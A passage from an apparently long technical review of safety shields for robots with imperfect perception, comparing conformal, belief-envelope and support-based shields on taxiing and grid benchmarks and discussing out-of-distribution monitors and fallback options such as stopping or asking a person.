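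If no state reaches the threshold, C is empty and the formula permits every action. Some versions of conformal prediction never produce empty sets. With the others, the shield should treat an empty set as containing every state.

### The taxiing study

Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield in a simulator, where a small wheeled robot stood in for an aircraft that must follow the centreline of a taxiway. A neural network estimated the robot's state from camera images. There were 15 possible states, combining five distances from the centreline with three headings. The agent could go straight, turn left or turn right, and each command had a 10 per cent chance of producing one of the other two movements.

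The researchers split 5,500 images into 60 per cent for training, 10 per cent for validation, 15 per cent for calibration and 15 per cent for testing. They counted how often each true state produced each set in the 825 test images. A model-checking program used those frequencies to calculate how likely a run of up to 30 steps was to succeed, to get stuck, and to fail by leaving the taxiway or rotating too far. The baseline was a shield that treated the network's single best estimate as correct.

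Raising the coverage from 0.95 to 0.99 and 0.995 made failures rarer, but the agent got stuck more often. It succeeded more often than the baseline at 0.95, where it seldom got stuck, and less often at the two higher settings. The baseline never got stuck, because each state on its own permitted at least one action. The figures for the highest setting are based on little data, since sets with 99.5 per cent coverage would miss the true state in only about four of the 825 test images.

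In the published model of the taxiway, the agent gets stuck, for example, when the aircraft is far to the left of the centreline and the network cannot determine whether the aircraft points left or right. If it points left, going straight takes it off the taxiway and turning left rotates it too far, so only turning right is safe. If it points right, turning right rotates it too far. No action is safe in both states, so the shield blocks all three.

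Scarbro and colleagues published their results as curves, but *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) gives numbers. Scarbro and Mangal ran the same conformal shield with a trained controller, mainly to compare it with their own shield, which uses bounds on the detector's error rates. Each setting had 200 runs of 20 steps.

| Coverage | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
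|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.995 | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |

The higher setting prevented most failures by stopping the aircraft. Of the runs that did not get stuck, about 86 per cent failed, compared with 75 per cent at the lower setting, so there is no sign that larger sets led to better steering. Stopping may be acceptable on a taxiway, where a pilot can take over, but the aircraft completed only one journey in fifty at the higher setting, which is too few to be of much use.

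### A guarantee left to future work

According to the 2025 paper's abstract, the shield's rule results in "local safety". The text defines this to mean that when the shield permits an action, there should be a probability of at least 1 − α that some later course of action can keep the risk of failure within the limit λ, assuming perfect perception from then on. This is already a modest guarantee, because perception will not become perfect at the next step.

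The paper does not prove this guarantee, however. Scarbro and colleagues write that they would "ideally" like to provide it, which would be straightforward if the calibration data came from the states that the shielded agent visits. In their formal account, the data instead come from an unshielded agent that chooses actions at random. In the experiment, they came from placing the robot at random points on the taxiway. The paper leaves both the local guarantee and a global one, covering a whole run, to future work. The abstract therefore describes the goal of the construction, and the evidence that the construction improves safety comes from the experiment.

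The obstacle is *control-based shift*, in which a new policy or shield changes which states the agent visits. The detector's error rate in each state stays the same, but the average across states changes. Suppose the sets in the kitchen contain the true label 99.5 per cent of the time when the camera can see the gripper and 90 per cent of the time when the robot's arm hides it. The table gives the average for two ways of moving around the kitchen.

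| | Steps with the gripper hidden | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration runs | 5% | 99.0% |
| Runs with the shield | 30% | 96.7% |

The sets miss the true label more than three times as often with the shield, even though the camera and detector are the same. A robot could increase the miss rate just by learning where the shield interferes least.

Recalibrating on data collected with the shield running can change the threshold, which changes the shield and therefore which states the robot visits. Scarbro and colleagues suggest repeatedly calibrating, running the shielded agent in simulation, and recalibrating on the results. They did not test whether this process converges.

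Calibrating each state separately would avoid the problem. If the sets contain the true state 99 per cent of the time in every state, that coverage holds whichever states the agent visits most, provided that labelling errors depend only on the current state. The taxiing study had too little data for this. Its 825 calibration images average 55 per state, but 99 per cent coverage needs at least 99 images per state, and 99.5 per cent needs at least 199. Separate calibration also does not protect against changes in each state's error rate, for example from a different camera in the new kitchen.

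### Tracking a set of automaton states

The taxiing rule depends only on where the aircraft is now, so the study needed no automaton. The following extension to safety automata is a derivation that none of these experiments tested.

If the detector supplies a set C of possible labels, the tracker can keep a set Q of possible automaton states. At each step, the new set is

Q′ = {δ(q, L) : q ∈ Q, L ∈ C},

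and the shield permits an action only if permitted(x, q) contains it for every q in Q. As long as every C has contained the true label, Q contains the true automaton state. The shield then permits nothing that the true state forbids, which is the condition that the original safety proof needs. The map of the kitchen must still be right as well.

The table shows how Q changes under the kitchen rule.

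| Possible labels | From {clean} | From {contaminated} | From {clean, contaminated} |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | {clean} | {contaminated} | {clean, contaminated} |
| ∅ or {m} | {clean, contaminated} | {contaminated} | {clean, contaminated} |
| ∅ or {w} | {clean} | {clean, contaminated} | {clean, contaminated} |
| {m} | {contaminated} | {contaminated} | {contaminated} |
| {w} | {clean} | {clean} | {clean} |
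| ∅ or {s} | {clean} | {contaminated, violation} | {clean, contaminated, violation} |

One doubtful image of meat takes a clean robot to {clean, contaminated}, where the shield blocks the salad bowl and the shelf. Any number of clear images of an empty gripper leave it there. Only an unambiguous wash lifts the restriction, and "∅ or {w}" does not count as one. If the detector gives "∅ or {m}" on 2 per cent of steps, the probability that a clean robot is under restriction after 50 steps is

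1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Keeping the guarantee therefore means over-blocking when labels are uncertain, and the over-blocking builds up until the next clearly detected wash. A set of possible states treats a 49 per cent chance of contamination the same as a 0.01 per cent chance, whereas a belief that assigns a probability to each automaton state would distinguish them. Scarbro and Mangal make the same criticism of an earlier kind of shield that records only which states are possible.

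Doubt about s is worse, because in the contaminated state a single "∅ or {s}" from the touch sensor adds violation to Q and stops the robot permanently. As with a belief, the designers can leave violation out of Q and have a person inspect the salad. This does not weaken the protection, because the true state is always one of the others until the robot breaks the rule.

The tracker can use the robot's position to remove some of the doubt, as it can with a belief. If the map shows no meat within the robot's reach, the tracker can delete {m} from the set of possible labels.

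Using separate detectors for m, s and w in a kitchen can also lower coverage. Each detector reports "true", "false" or "either", and the possible labels are all the combinations those reports allow. If each report has 99 per cent coverage, the combination may have only 97 per cent. The taxiing study also combined two sets, one for distance and one for heading, so if each had 95 per cent coverage, the pair could have had as little as 90 per cent.

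### A coverage budget for a whole run

The safety proof needs every set in a run to contain the true label, since a single miss can remove the true state from Q. With 99 per cent coverage and independent errors, the probability that all the sets in a run of 100 steps are right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Clustered errors would change this figure, but by a union bound the probability of at least one miss in T steps is at most Tα, however the errors depend on one another. For a 95 per cent chance of no misses in 100 steps, α must be 0.05/100 = 0.0005, or 99.95 per cent coverage at each step. Assuming independence would relax this only to 0.00051. Such a small α needs at least 1,999 calibration images. If {m} is calibrated separately, all of these must show meat contact, and collecting them would take about 200,000 frames chosen at random.

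The other drawback is that the sets get larger. In the taxiing runs of 20 steps, 99.5 per cent coverage would give at least a 90 per cent chance that every set contained the true state, if exchangeability held. At that coverage, the aircraft completed 2 per cent of its journeys.

The budget is stricter than the kitchen rule requires, because a correctly reported wash or contact with meat puts the true state back in Q. The risk to any one salad therefore depends only on the steps since the last such report. If the robot washes every 20 steps and the sets report each wash correctly, α = 0.0005 limits that risk to about 1 per cent.

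Designers can also calibrate on whole runs, using the worst result from step 2 of the procedure in each recorded run to set q̂. If the runs are exchangeable, the sets contain the true label in every frame of a new run with probability 1 − α, and the threshold reflects any clustering of errors. A 95 per cent guarantee needs at least 19 runs with a label for every frame. With only 19, the single worst image determines the threshold, so the sets will probably be large.

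Both approaches fix the length of the run in advance. *Time-uniform* bounds hold at all steps simultaneously. Scarbro and colleagues cite work from 2023 that applies them to controllers with cameras, but the systems in that work move continuously instead of between a finite number of states.

### Corrections for a changing policy

Several recent methods are designed to keep coverage when the policy changes. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (2025) deals with a planner whose choices affect how other agents move. Every policy update breaks exchangeability, so the method adds a margin to the threshold before the new policy takes effect. The margin is the size of the policy change multiplied by a constant that bounds how strongly the other agents can react. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative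 Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar margin and assumes a known bound on how far a policy change can move the scores.

Such a bound is plausible for the path of a nearby vehicle, which changes gradually, but is harder to justify for an image detector. A small policy change may move the gripper behind the robot's arm, where the score for {m} could drop from 0.9 to almost zero. There is also little room for a margin. In the example with q̂ = 0.93, a margin of 0.05 lowers the score a label needs from 0.07 to 0.02, and a margin of 0.07 puts every label in every set.

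Another approach reweights the calibration data to match the states that the new policy will visit. In the hidden-gripper example, the share of steps with the gripper hidden rises from 5 to 30 per cent, so each image of such a step would count six times as much as before. The designers must know these shares before they run the new policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) takes this approach, starting from a policy already known to be safe. It acknowledges that conformal methods have been held back in practice because the ratios of new to old shares are hard to evaluate, particularly for high-dimensional data. A model of the kitchen could supply the ratios for gripper positions, but not for everything that affects an image.

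Adaptive methods enlarge the sets after a miss and shrink them after a run of successes. They don't require a forecast of the new policy's behaviour, but they do require the true label soon after each step. Weather forecasters have this label by the next day, but a kitchen robot that missed a contact with raw chicken may never get it. Even if it does, the larger sets come too late to stop it from contaminating the first salad.

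Another option is to skip the labels and test the complete system. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) runs the final controller from randomly chosen starting states and counts the runs that end in failure. If none of 1,000 runs fails, the probability of a safe run is at least 99.7 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This bound needs no coverage budget because the runs already include the detectors' mistakes and the shield's responses to them. It assumes that the starting states come from the same distribution as in real use, and someone has to determine whether each run broke the rule. It also applies only to the tested policy, so a robot that keeps learning behind its shield would need another 1,000 runs after every update.

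## Can bounds on the detector's error rates restore the guarantee?

Conformal sets can lose their coverage when the shield changes which states the robot visits. A guarantee based on the detector's error rate in each state would still hold after this change, provided those rates do not depend on how often the robot visits each state. The simplest such guarantee depends only on which errors are possible, not on how often they occur.

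### Shields that track what is possible

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, built a shield that tracks the *belief support*, which is the set of states the agent may be in. If the support is B and the agent takes action a and then observes o, the new support is

B′ = {s′ : some s in B can lead to s′ under a, and s′ can produce o}.

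The shield permits an action only if, from every support that may result, some policy is certain to avoid all unsafe states. A state with a one-in-a-million chance therefore counts as much as a likely one, so the designers need only a list of the possible transitions and observations, not their probabilities. As with an ordinary shield's model, the list may include transitions that never happen but must not omit any that do.

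Carr and colleagues tested the shield in six grid worlds where the agent had limited information about its position or surroundings. An unshielded agent broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 out of 5,000 training episodes, and a shielded agent broke it in none. The shield had a correct list of what could happen in each world.

With a learned detector, such a list is much less informative. Testing can rarely show that an error is impossible, so we must assume that nearly every state can produce nearly every label, and a label rules out almost no states. Suppose the kitchen robot may have touched meat, and the detector for w occasionally reports a wash that did not happen. A report of w never removes "contaminated" from the support. Unless the model guarantees that a visit to the sink cleans the gripper, the shield will keep blocking the salad however often the robot washes.

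Computation is a further obstacle, because a model with 50 states has about 10¹⁵ possible supports and the worst-case computing time grows exponentially with the size of the model. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and computes a shield for each. Each part also includes the states just across its border, so that its shield can check whether leaving is safe. The paper reports shields for environments 100 times larger than earlier methods could handle. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) also combines safe regions computed for separate parts of a model. Dividing the model reduces computation but does not make the labels more informative.

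### From possible errors to error rates

Scarbro and Mangal use labelled data to bound how often each error occurs. For every true state s and detector output o, they count how often the detector returned o in s and calculate a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the probability Z(o | s). These intervals are valid for any sample size, but narrow ones need many labelled images. For example, if the detector for m missed 10 of 100 contacts with meat, the 95 per cent interval for its missed-detection rate runs from 4.9 to 17.6 per cent.

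The guarantee requires all the intervals to be right at once. To achieve this with the required probability λ, the designers divide the remaining 1 − λ among the intervals. A model with 16 states and 16 outputs has 256 intervals, so for λ = 0.95 each must be right with a probability of about 99.98 per cent. This makes each interval wider than it would be on its own.

If the rates were known exactly, the shield could update a single belief b with Bayes' rule:

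b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′) · Σ_s T(s, a, s′) · b(s),

where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. With intervals, many beliefs are consistent with the same history. The shield therefore tracks an *envelope*, a set that contains all of them. The exact set soon becomes too complicated to compute, so Scarbro and Mangal keep only the lowest and highest probability of each state. They find these limits by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. Their approximations can make the envelope too large, but they never exclude a belief that the intervals allow.

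The shield then applies the single-belief threshold rule, with β = 1 − ε, to the belief in the envelope that makes the action look least safe. It permits the action only if, under that belief, an ordinary shield with perfect perception would permit it with probability at least β.

### An example with two states

Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the update with two states that never change. The probability of state 1 is currently between 0.4 and 0.6, and the detector has two possible outputs.

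| True state | Probability of output o | Probability of the other output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70–0.90 | 0.10–0.30 |
| 2 | 0.20–0.40 | 0.60–0.80 |

If the detector outputs o, state 1 becomes more likely. Its lowest possible probability combines the lowest starting belief with the least favourable error rates:

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.538.

The highest is

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.871.

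If an action is safe only in state 1 and β is 0.6, the interval shield blocks it because the lower limit, 0.538, is below β. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would calculate 0.73 and permit the action. A second o would raise the lower limit to 0.67, and the interval shield would then permit it too.

Conflicting outputs make the envelope wider. If the other output follows the first o, the probability of state 1 lies between 0.13 and 0.77. Part of this width comes from letting the error rates take different values within their intervals at each step. If the rates were unknown but fixed, the range would be 0.20 to 0.66. Scarbro and Mangal chose the more cautious assumption because it protects against rates that change during a run and lets the shield update the envelope without revisiting the whole history.

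### A guarantee that weakens at every step

The resulting theorem has two probabilities. With probability at least λ over the labelled data, the shield keeps the system in a chosen set of safe states for H steps with probability at least

(βγ)ᴴ.

Here γ is the lowest probability of staying in the safe set after an action that the ordinary shield permits. At each step, the chosen action is one of these with probability at least β, and the system then stays in the safe set with probability at least γ. Multiplying these probabilities over H steps gives the bound.

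The bound falls quickly as the number of steps grows. With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, it guarantees only a 36 per cent probability of safety over 20 steps, and 0.6 per cent over 100. Guaranteeing 95 per cent over 20 steps would require β to be about 0.9974.

Runs were safer than the bound guaranteed because few steps use the whole 5 per cent allowance. In the taxiing experiment described below, 66 per cent avoided failure at β = 0.95, compared with the guaranteed 36 per cent. But a much higher β would block many more actions, partly because the envelope is larger than necessary. To estimate the excess, Scarbro and Mangal compared the worst belief in the envelope with the worst of many sampled beliefs that were definitely possible. The envelope's safety estimate was lower by an average of 0.048 per action. Sampling can miss the worst possible belief, so the true excess may be smaller, but 0.048 is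 almost the entire allowance of 0.05 at β = 0.95.

A risk budget would give a more useful guarantee. Suppose γ is 1, and let rₜ be the worst-case probability that the action taken at step t is unsafe. If the shield permits an action only while r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ stays at or below 0.05, the probability that the robot ever takes a forbidden action is at most 5 per cent, however long the run. This follows from the union bound that set the coverage budget for conformal sets. In the kitchen, waiting on the bench would add no risk, while touching salad ten times at a risk of 0.5 per cent each would use up the budget. The robot would then have to leave the salad alone whenever there was any doubt about contamination.

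Scarbro and Mangal did not test such a budget. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* includes an "optimistic" shield that also adds up risks, but it multiplies each risk by the probability of reaching the point where it arises. It therefore blocks less, and it does not limit the total risk across all possible runs.

### Five shields on four benchmarks

Scarbro and Mangal compared their shield with four others on the benchmarks in the table.

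| Benchmark | Task | States | Detector outputs | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Keep a taxiing aircraft near the centreline | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Obstacle | Cross a grid without hitting an obstacle | 50 | 3 | 25 |
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | 82 | 82 | 15 |
| Refuel | Cross a grid without crashing or running out of fuel | 344 | 29 | 30 |

The error rates for TaxiNet came from data on a real taxiing system's perception errors, and those for CartPole came from a detector trained for the study. The errors in the other two were artificial. A trained controller could solve the original Refuel almost perfectly, so the researchers made it harder by hiding whether the rover had crashed and whether it had any fuel left.

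The shields differed in what they remembered:

- The memoryless shield used only the current output and assumed beforehand that every state was equally likely.
- The single-belief shield updated one belief, using a single estimate of each error rate.
- The envelope shield was the interval shield described above.
- The sampling shield tracked up to 500 beliefs drawn from those the intervals allow. It was faster than the envelope shield but could miss the worst belief, so it had no guarantee.
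- The support-based shield followed the method of Carr and colleagues.

In each run, a neural network trained without a shield proposed the actions, and the shield replaced any blocked action with a random permitted one. The run counted as stuck if no action was permitted. There were 200 runs for every combination of shield, benchmark and setting, and the shields with a threshold were tested at nine values of β from 0.50 to 0.95. The table gives the percentage of runs that failed and the percentage that got stuck, at the value of β with the fewest failures. The remaining runs finished safely.

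| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 8.5 failed, 91.5 stuck | 1 failed, 99 stuck | 1.5 failed, 0 stuck | 0 failed, 97.5 stuck |
| Single belief | 35.5 failed, 15.5 stuck | 16 failed, 52.5 stuck | 1.5 failed, 0 stuck | 0 failed, 84 stuck |
| Envelope | 25.5 failed, 21.5 stuck | 5.5 failed, 80.5 stuck | Not feasible | Not feasible |
| Sampling | 26.5 failed, 26.5 stuck | 8.5 failed, 86 stuck | 0.5 failed, 0 stuck | 0 failed, 100 stuck |
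| Support-based | 9 failed, 91 stuck | 1 failed, 99 stuck | 1.5 failed, 0 stuck | Not feasible |

In CartPole, the current output almost identifies the state, so all the feasible shields did about equally well and the one needing the least computation was good enough. In TaxiNet and Obstacle, one output is consistent with several states that require different actions, and the memoryless and support-based shields stopped nearly every run. For TaxiNet, the support-based method found no support from which safety was certain.

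The envelope shield failed less often than the single-belief shield on both of these benchmarks, but it got stuck more often. If the designers instead choose β to maximise safe completions, the single-belief shield does better. It completed 63 per cent of runs on TaxiNet, compared with 53 per cent for the envelope shield, and 42 per cent on Obstacle, compared with 31 per cent.

Refuel was an exception, where the memoryless shield with β at 0.50 completed 97 per cent of runs and never got stuck, while the best single-belief result was 62 per cent. A shield with a memory assigns a steadily lower probability to there being fuel left and eventually stops the rover. The memoryless shield starts afresh at each step and probably intervenes little at such a low threshold. Much of its success may therefore be due to the controller, but the comparison did not include the controller without a shield.

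### Is the envelope worth its cost?

The envelope shield's advantage on TaxiNet is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers chose each threshold using the same runs they reported, which tends to understate the lowest failure rate. The shield failed in 25.5 per cent of runs at β = 0.90 but in 34 per cent at the stricter 0.95, which suggests chance played some part.

Scarbro and Mangal also tested error rates chosen from within the intervals to cause as many failures as possible. On TaxiNet, the envelope shield failed in 27 per cent of runs and the single-belief shield in 37.5 per cent. But the gap in failure rates almost disappeared in a further experiment that used such error rates and varied the width of the intervals. The envelope shield's best result was 27 per cent of runs failed and 19.5 per cent stuck, while the single-belief shield's was 29.5 per cent failed and only 0.5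 per cent stuck.

Whether fewer failures justify more stuck runs depends on how bad a failure is compared with a stuck run. Suppose a stuck run has a penalty of 1, a failure has a penalty of F, and a safe completion has none. In the main TaxiNet results, the total penalty for 100 runs is 25.5F + 21.5 with the envelope shield. It is 36F + 1 with the single-belief shield at β = 0.90, where 36 per cent of runs failed and 1 per cent got stuck. Leaving the aircraft parked has a penalty of 100. The envelope shield has the lowest penalty of the three only if a failure is between about 2 and 3.1 times as bad as a stuck run. If failures are worse than that, the aircraft should stay parked. A shield can make good use of uncertain information, but with a detector this poor, the designers would gain more from improving the detector.

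Computing time also limits the envelope shield. On TaxiNet, each decision took 83 milliseconds on average, compared with 21 for the sampling shield and less than 0.01 for the single-belief shield. A robot that makes ten decisions a second has 100 milliseconds for each, so the envelope shield would barely be fast enough with 16 states, and it was impractical with CartPole's 82. The sampling shield could handle Refuel, but it needed 384 milliseconds per decision.

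### Intervals against conformal sets

Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shields with the conformal shield of Scarbro and colleagues. All the shields used the same taxiing model and controller, with the simulated camera system from the conformal study in place of the real perception data. The table compares the conformal result given earlier with those of the other shields, each at the setting with the fewest failures.

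| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single belief | 47% | 15% | 38% |
| Envelope | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Sampling | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| Conformal, 99.5% coverage | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |

Among the runs that did not get stuck, 59 per cent failed with the envelope shield, 55 per cent with the single-belief shield and 86 per cent with the conformal shield. The envelope shield's advantage over the single-belief shield therefore came from getting stuck more often, as did the conformal shield's low overall failure rate. The differences between the belief shields are uncertain because their published confidence intervals are as wide as 100 runs would give, not the stated 200.

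The belief shields probably got stuck less often because they combine successive outputs and weigh each state by its probability, which the conformal shield does not do. The main theoretical argument for intervals is that they should hold up better when the policy changes, but the experiment did not test this.

### What a safety automaton would need

None of these benchmarks includes a safety automaton, so applying the interval shield to the kitchen rule requires further steps that nobody has tested.

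The hidden state would have to combine the automaton state with the current label. If the robot's position is known, the kitchen needs only six combinations: clean with ∅, {s} or {w}, contaminated with ∅ or {m}, and violation. An envelope over six states should be feasible. To handle repeated looks at one object, the state would also have to record which of ten objects are meat, which would make the model far larger than the envelope shield could handle in the experiments.

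Each proposition needs one interval for its missed-detection rate and another for its false-alarm rate, which makes six for m, s and w. Covering every combination of four true labels and eight possible reports would take 32. Six are enough only if the detectors' errors are independent given the true label. If glare from wet steel makes one detector miss meat and another falsely report a wash, the designers need intervals for the joint errors.

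Suppose the detector for m missed 10 of 100 contacts and raised 50 false alarms in 1,000 other steps. For both intervals to hold together with 95 per cent probability, the designers must allow for a missed-detection rate of up to about 19 per cent and a false-alarm rate of up to about 7 per cent. As before, a clean robot has a 5 per cent chance of touching meat at each step. After one step without a report, the best estimate of the probability of contamination is 0.6 per cent, but the worst case is just over 1 per cent. With β = 0.99, the single-belief shield would permit the salad, but the interval shield would block it.

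These intervals can fail if the error rates change after calibration. Scarbro and Mangal assume a fixed error rate within each state, so they can ignore changes in which states the agent visits. But an error rate for "touching meat" averages over visible and hidden contacts, so it changes with the robot's behaviour, as conformal coverage does. Suppose the detector misses 2 per cent of visible contacts and 60 per cent of hidden ones. If a tenth of 1,000 calibration contacts are hidden, the interval for the overall miss rate is roughly 6 to 10 per cent. If the robot later hides four contacts in ten, the miss rate rises to 25 per cent.

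Errors that persist from frame to frame also break the guarantee, even if the error rates are allowed to vary within their intervals at each step. If the detector has a 90 per cent chance of missing a frame after missing the previous one, and the interval for the miss rate ends at 19 per cent, the true rate is outside the interval. Adding a hidden state for a blocked camera, as suggested for the hidden Markov filter, would address both problems, but it would require separate error rates for blocked and clear views, and therefore labelled examples of each.

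The shield also needs a model of the new kitchen's dynamics, including how often a visit to the tray leads to contact with meat and how often a visit to the sink cleans the gripper. Scarbro and Mangal assume that these probabilities are known exactly. The earlier figure of 4.3 per cent for a kitchen that handles more meat shows that underestimating the contact rate can matter more than uncertainty about the detector. The designers could put intervals on these probabilities too, but this would widen the envelope and require more computation, and they would have to repeat the measurements whenever the menu or the layout of the bench changed.

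## When should the shield stop trusting its labels?

Scarbro and Mangal use *deployment shift* to mean that the detector's error rates in each state differ between the calibration data and the place of use. New lighting can cause this by changing how often the detector misses a contact. Control-based shift leaves those rates unchanged, as when a new menu changes only how often the robot touches meat.

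Deployment shift undermines measured error rates, calibrated probabilities and conformal coverage. Suppose the detector for m missed 10 of 100 contacts in the first kitchen but misses 40 per cent under the new kitchen's red heat lamps. The 95 per cent interval for the miss rate, 4.9 to 17.6 per cent, does not contain the new rate, and more images from the first kitchen would only narrow the interval around the old one. A belief shield that still used the old rate would underestimate the risk of contamination after a step in which the detector did not report m. Similarly, if the lamps push the score for {m} below the cut-off in a tenth of contacts, the conformal sets miss those contacts, whatever coverage the designers chose.

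A robot in operation has no true labels to reveal the change, so designers look for indirect evidence, usually that the images no longer resemble the training or calibration data. Such images are called *out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs. A monitor scores how unfamiliar each input is and triggers a fallback when the score passes a threshold.

### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

The easiest score to obtain is the detector's own confidence, which requires no extra training. If its most probable label usually scores 0.99 and now scores 0.55, the image may be unlike those it was trained on. But networks can also assign high confidence to wrong labels when an object was absent from their training data.

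A second kind of score uses distance in *feature space*. The network turns each image into a list of numbers before it outputs a label, and the monitor measures how far that list is from those of the training images. A third kind uses an *ensemble*, several detectors trained separately on the same task. Their labels tend to match on familiar images, so a mismatch suggests an unfamiliar one, but this method requires running several networks.

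Language models can assess what a scene means as well as how it looks. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) uses them in two ways. In the fast method, an object detector describes the scene in words, a language model turns the description into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and the monitor compares this embedding with those of scenes the robot has handled safely. In the slow method, a larger model uses the description to assess whether the scene is odd.

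They compared these methods on simulated driving scenes based on real failures, such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard.

| Score | Odd observations flagged | Normal observations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in the object detector's feature space | 40% | 13% |
| Image embedding (CLIP) | 86% | 5% |
| Text embedding, small model (MPNet) | 69% | 5% |
| Text embedding, larger model (Mistral) | 95% | 5% |
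| GPT-4 judging a description | 74% | 19% |
| GPT-4V reasoning about the image | 89% | 10% |

The larger text embedding did best, but the text methods received perfect lists of the objects in each scene, which a real camera system would not supply. Asking a model directly was less reliable, and *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) also calls plain prompting unreliable for safety-critical use. Asking directly was slow, too. On the researchers' drone computer, the small embedding model took 0.03 seconds and the larger one 0.32 seconds, while step-by-step answers from GPT-4 over the internet took 19 seconds on average.

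### False triggers per hour

Sinha and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of normal observations, so about 5 per cent of normal observations exceed it. Their fast monitor can check 20 observations a second. If a kitchen monitor did the same, the number of false triggers in an hour would be

20 × 3,600 × 0.05 = 3,600,

or one every second. Neighbouring frames tend to err together, so the operator would see fewer separate alarms. If the flagged frames came in runs of 40, there would be 90 alarms an hour, which is still far too many for a person to investigate. To produce only one flagged frame an hour, the per-frame rate would have to be 1 in 72,000, or about 0.0014 per cent.

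One solution is to set the threshold from whole runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) records 19 successful runs for each task and uses the highest score in any of them as the threshold. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of scoring above the threshold. With ten-minute runs, that gives at most 0.3 false triggers an hour.

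Scores may also drift as a task progresses, so *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a threshold that varies with the time since the run began, while still limiting false alarms over the whole run. Taking the 95th percentile separately at each time step would not limit them this way, because every step would add another chance of a false alarm. For this reason, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) includes the per-step threshold in its comparison but excludes it from its guarantee.

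Lasting shifts need a different kind of pooling. Suppose the monitor takes one frame every two seconds, far enough apart for the errors to be roughly independent, and triggers if at least 6 of the 30 frames in a minute exceed the 95th percentile for normal conditions. Without a shift, it triggers in 0.33 per cent of minutes, or about once every five hours. If the heat lamps push 40 per cent of frames above that threshold, it triggers within a minute 99 per cent of the time. A minute is fast enough to detect new lamps but too slow for a hand reaching towards a hot pan, so sudden hazards need a separate trigger that acts on a few frames.

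Thresholds set from successful runs limit false alarms but not missed failures, and they can go out of date. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that predicts task failure from the internal activity of a robot's control network. They calibrated it in ordinary conditions and then introduced clutter, new objects and different lighting. On a real robot running one control network, the monitor's F1 score averaged 0.41 over nine threshold settings, whereas predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73.

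Adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data raised the score to 0.54, still below that simple baseline. With a second control network, the same additions raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the baseline of 0.77. Kitchen designers could similarly calibrate under several kinds of lamp, but this prepares the monitor only for changes like those they included.

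### Choosing a fallback

Once the shield distrusts its labels, it needs a way to act without them. The table compares four options.

| Fallback | What it requires | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A position where staying still is safe | The robot is holding hot oil or blocking an exit |
| Switch to a verified backup controller | Sensors that the shift does not affect | The controller depends on the distrusted labels |
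| Assume the most restrictive automaton state | One state that permits only what every other non-violation state permits | No such state exists, or the robot is already somewhere that state forbids |
| Ask a person | Somewhere safe to wait for an answer | Harm would occur before the person responds |

Stopping needs no labels, but it is not always safe. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, asked at least 11 people to judge possible manoeuvres for a small vessel in each of 40 harbour scenes containing a fire, a diver's flag, a person in the water or a warning sign. Most raters accepted holding position in only 45 per cent of the scenes. The best language model chose an acceptable manoeuvre in 68 per cent, though with so few scenes the confidence intervals overlap. In simulations of the ten fire scenes, its choices moved the vessel an average of 3.5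 metres further from the fire within a minute.

A verified backup controller can do more than stop the robot. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a design that calculates which states a robot could soon reach and hands over to a safety controller if any of them are unsafe. This protects against collisions if the estimates of the robot's position and speed remain reliable, but it cannot keep contaminated grippers away from salad unless something else supplies the labels.

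Assuming the most restrictive state works well for the kitchen rule because every action permitted in the contaminated state is also permitted in the clean one. But the camera's reports of washing may now be wrong, so the robot needs another way to leave the contaminated state, such as a timer and flow meter on the tap or confirmation from a person. If the map of the salad may also be wrong, even the contaminated state's permissions are unreliable. Some rules have no suitable state to assume. For the robot with the hot pan and the knife, neither "a person is near" nor "nobody is near" is always the cautious assumption.

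The automaton's state also depends on labels it read before the trigger fired. If the pooled monitor takes a minute to detect the heat lamps, the automaton has already read a minute of unreliable labels. It may be in the clean state only because the detector missed a contact 40 seconds ago. Moving it to the contaminated state when the trigger fires accounts for such a miss, whereas only ignoring new labels would leave it in the wrong state.

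A person can resolve doubts that no sensor can, but not immediately. Christensen and colleagues cite an experiment on highly automated inland vessels in which taking control could take more than 20 seconds even in simple situations. In another, operators did worse when supervising three vessels than one. Calling a person can therefore end a fallback safely, but the robot still needs something to do while it waits.

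### Keeping the fallback within reach

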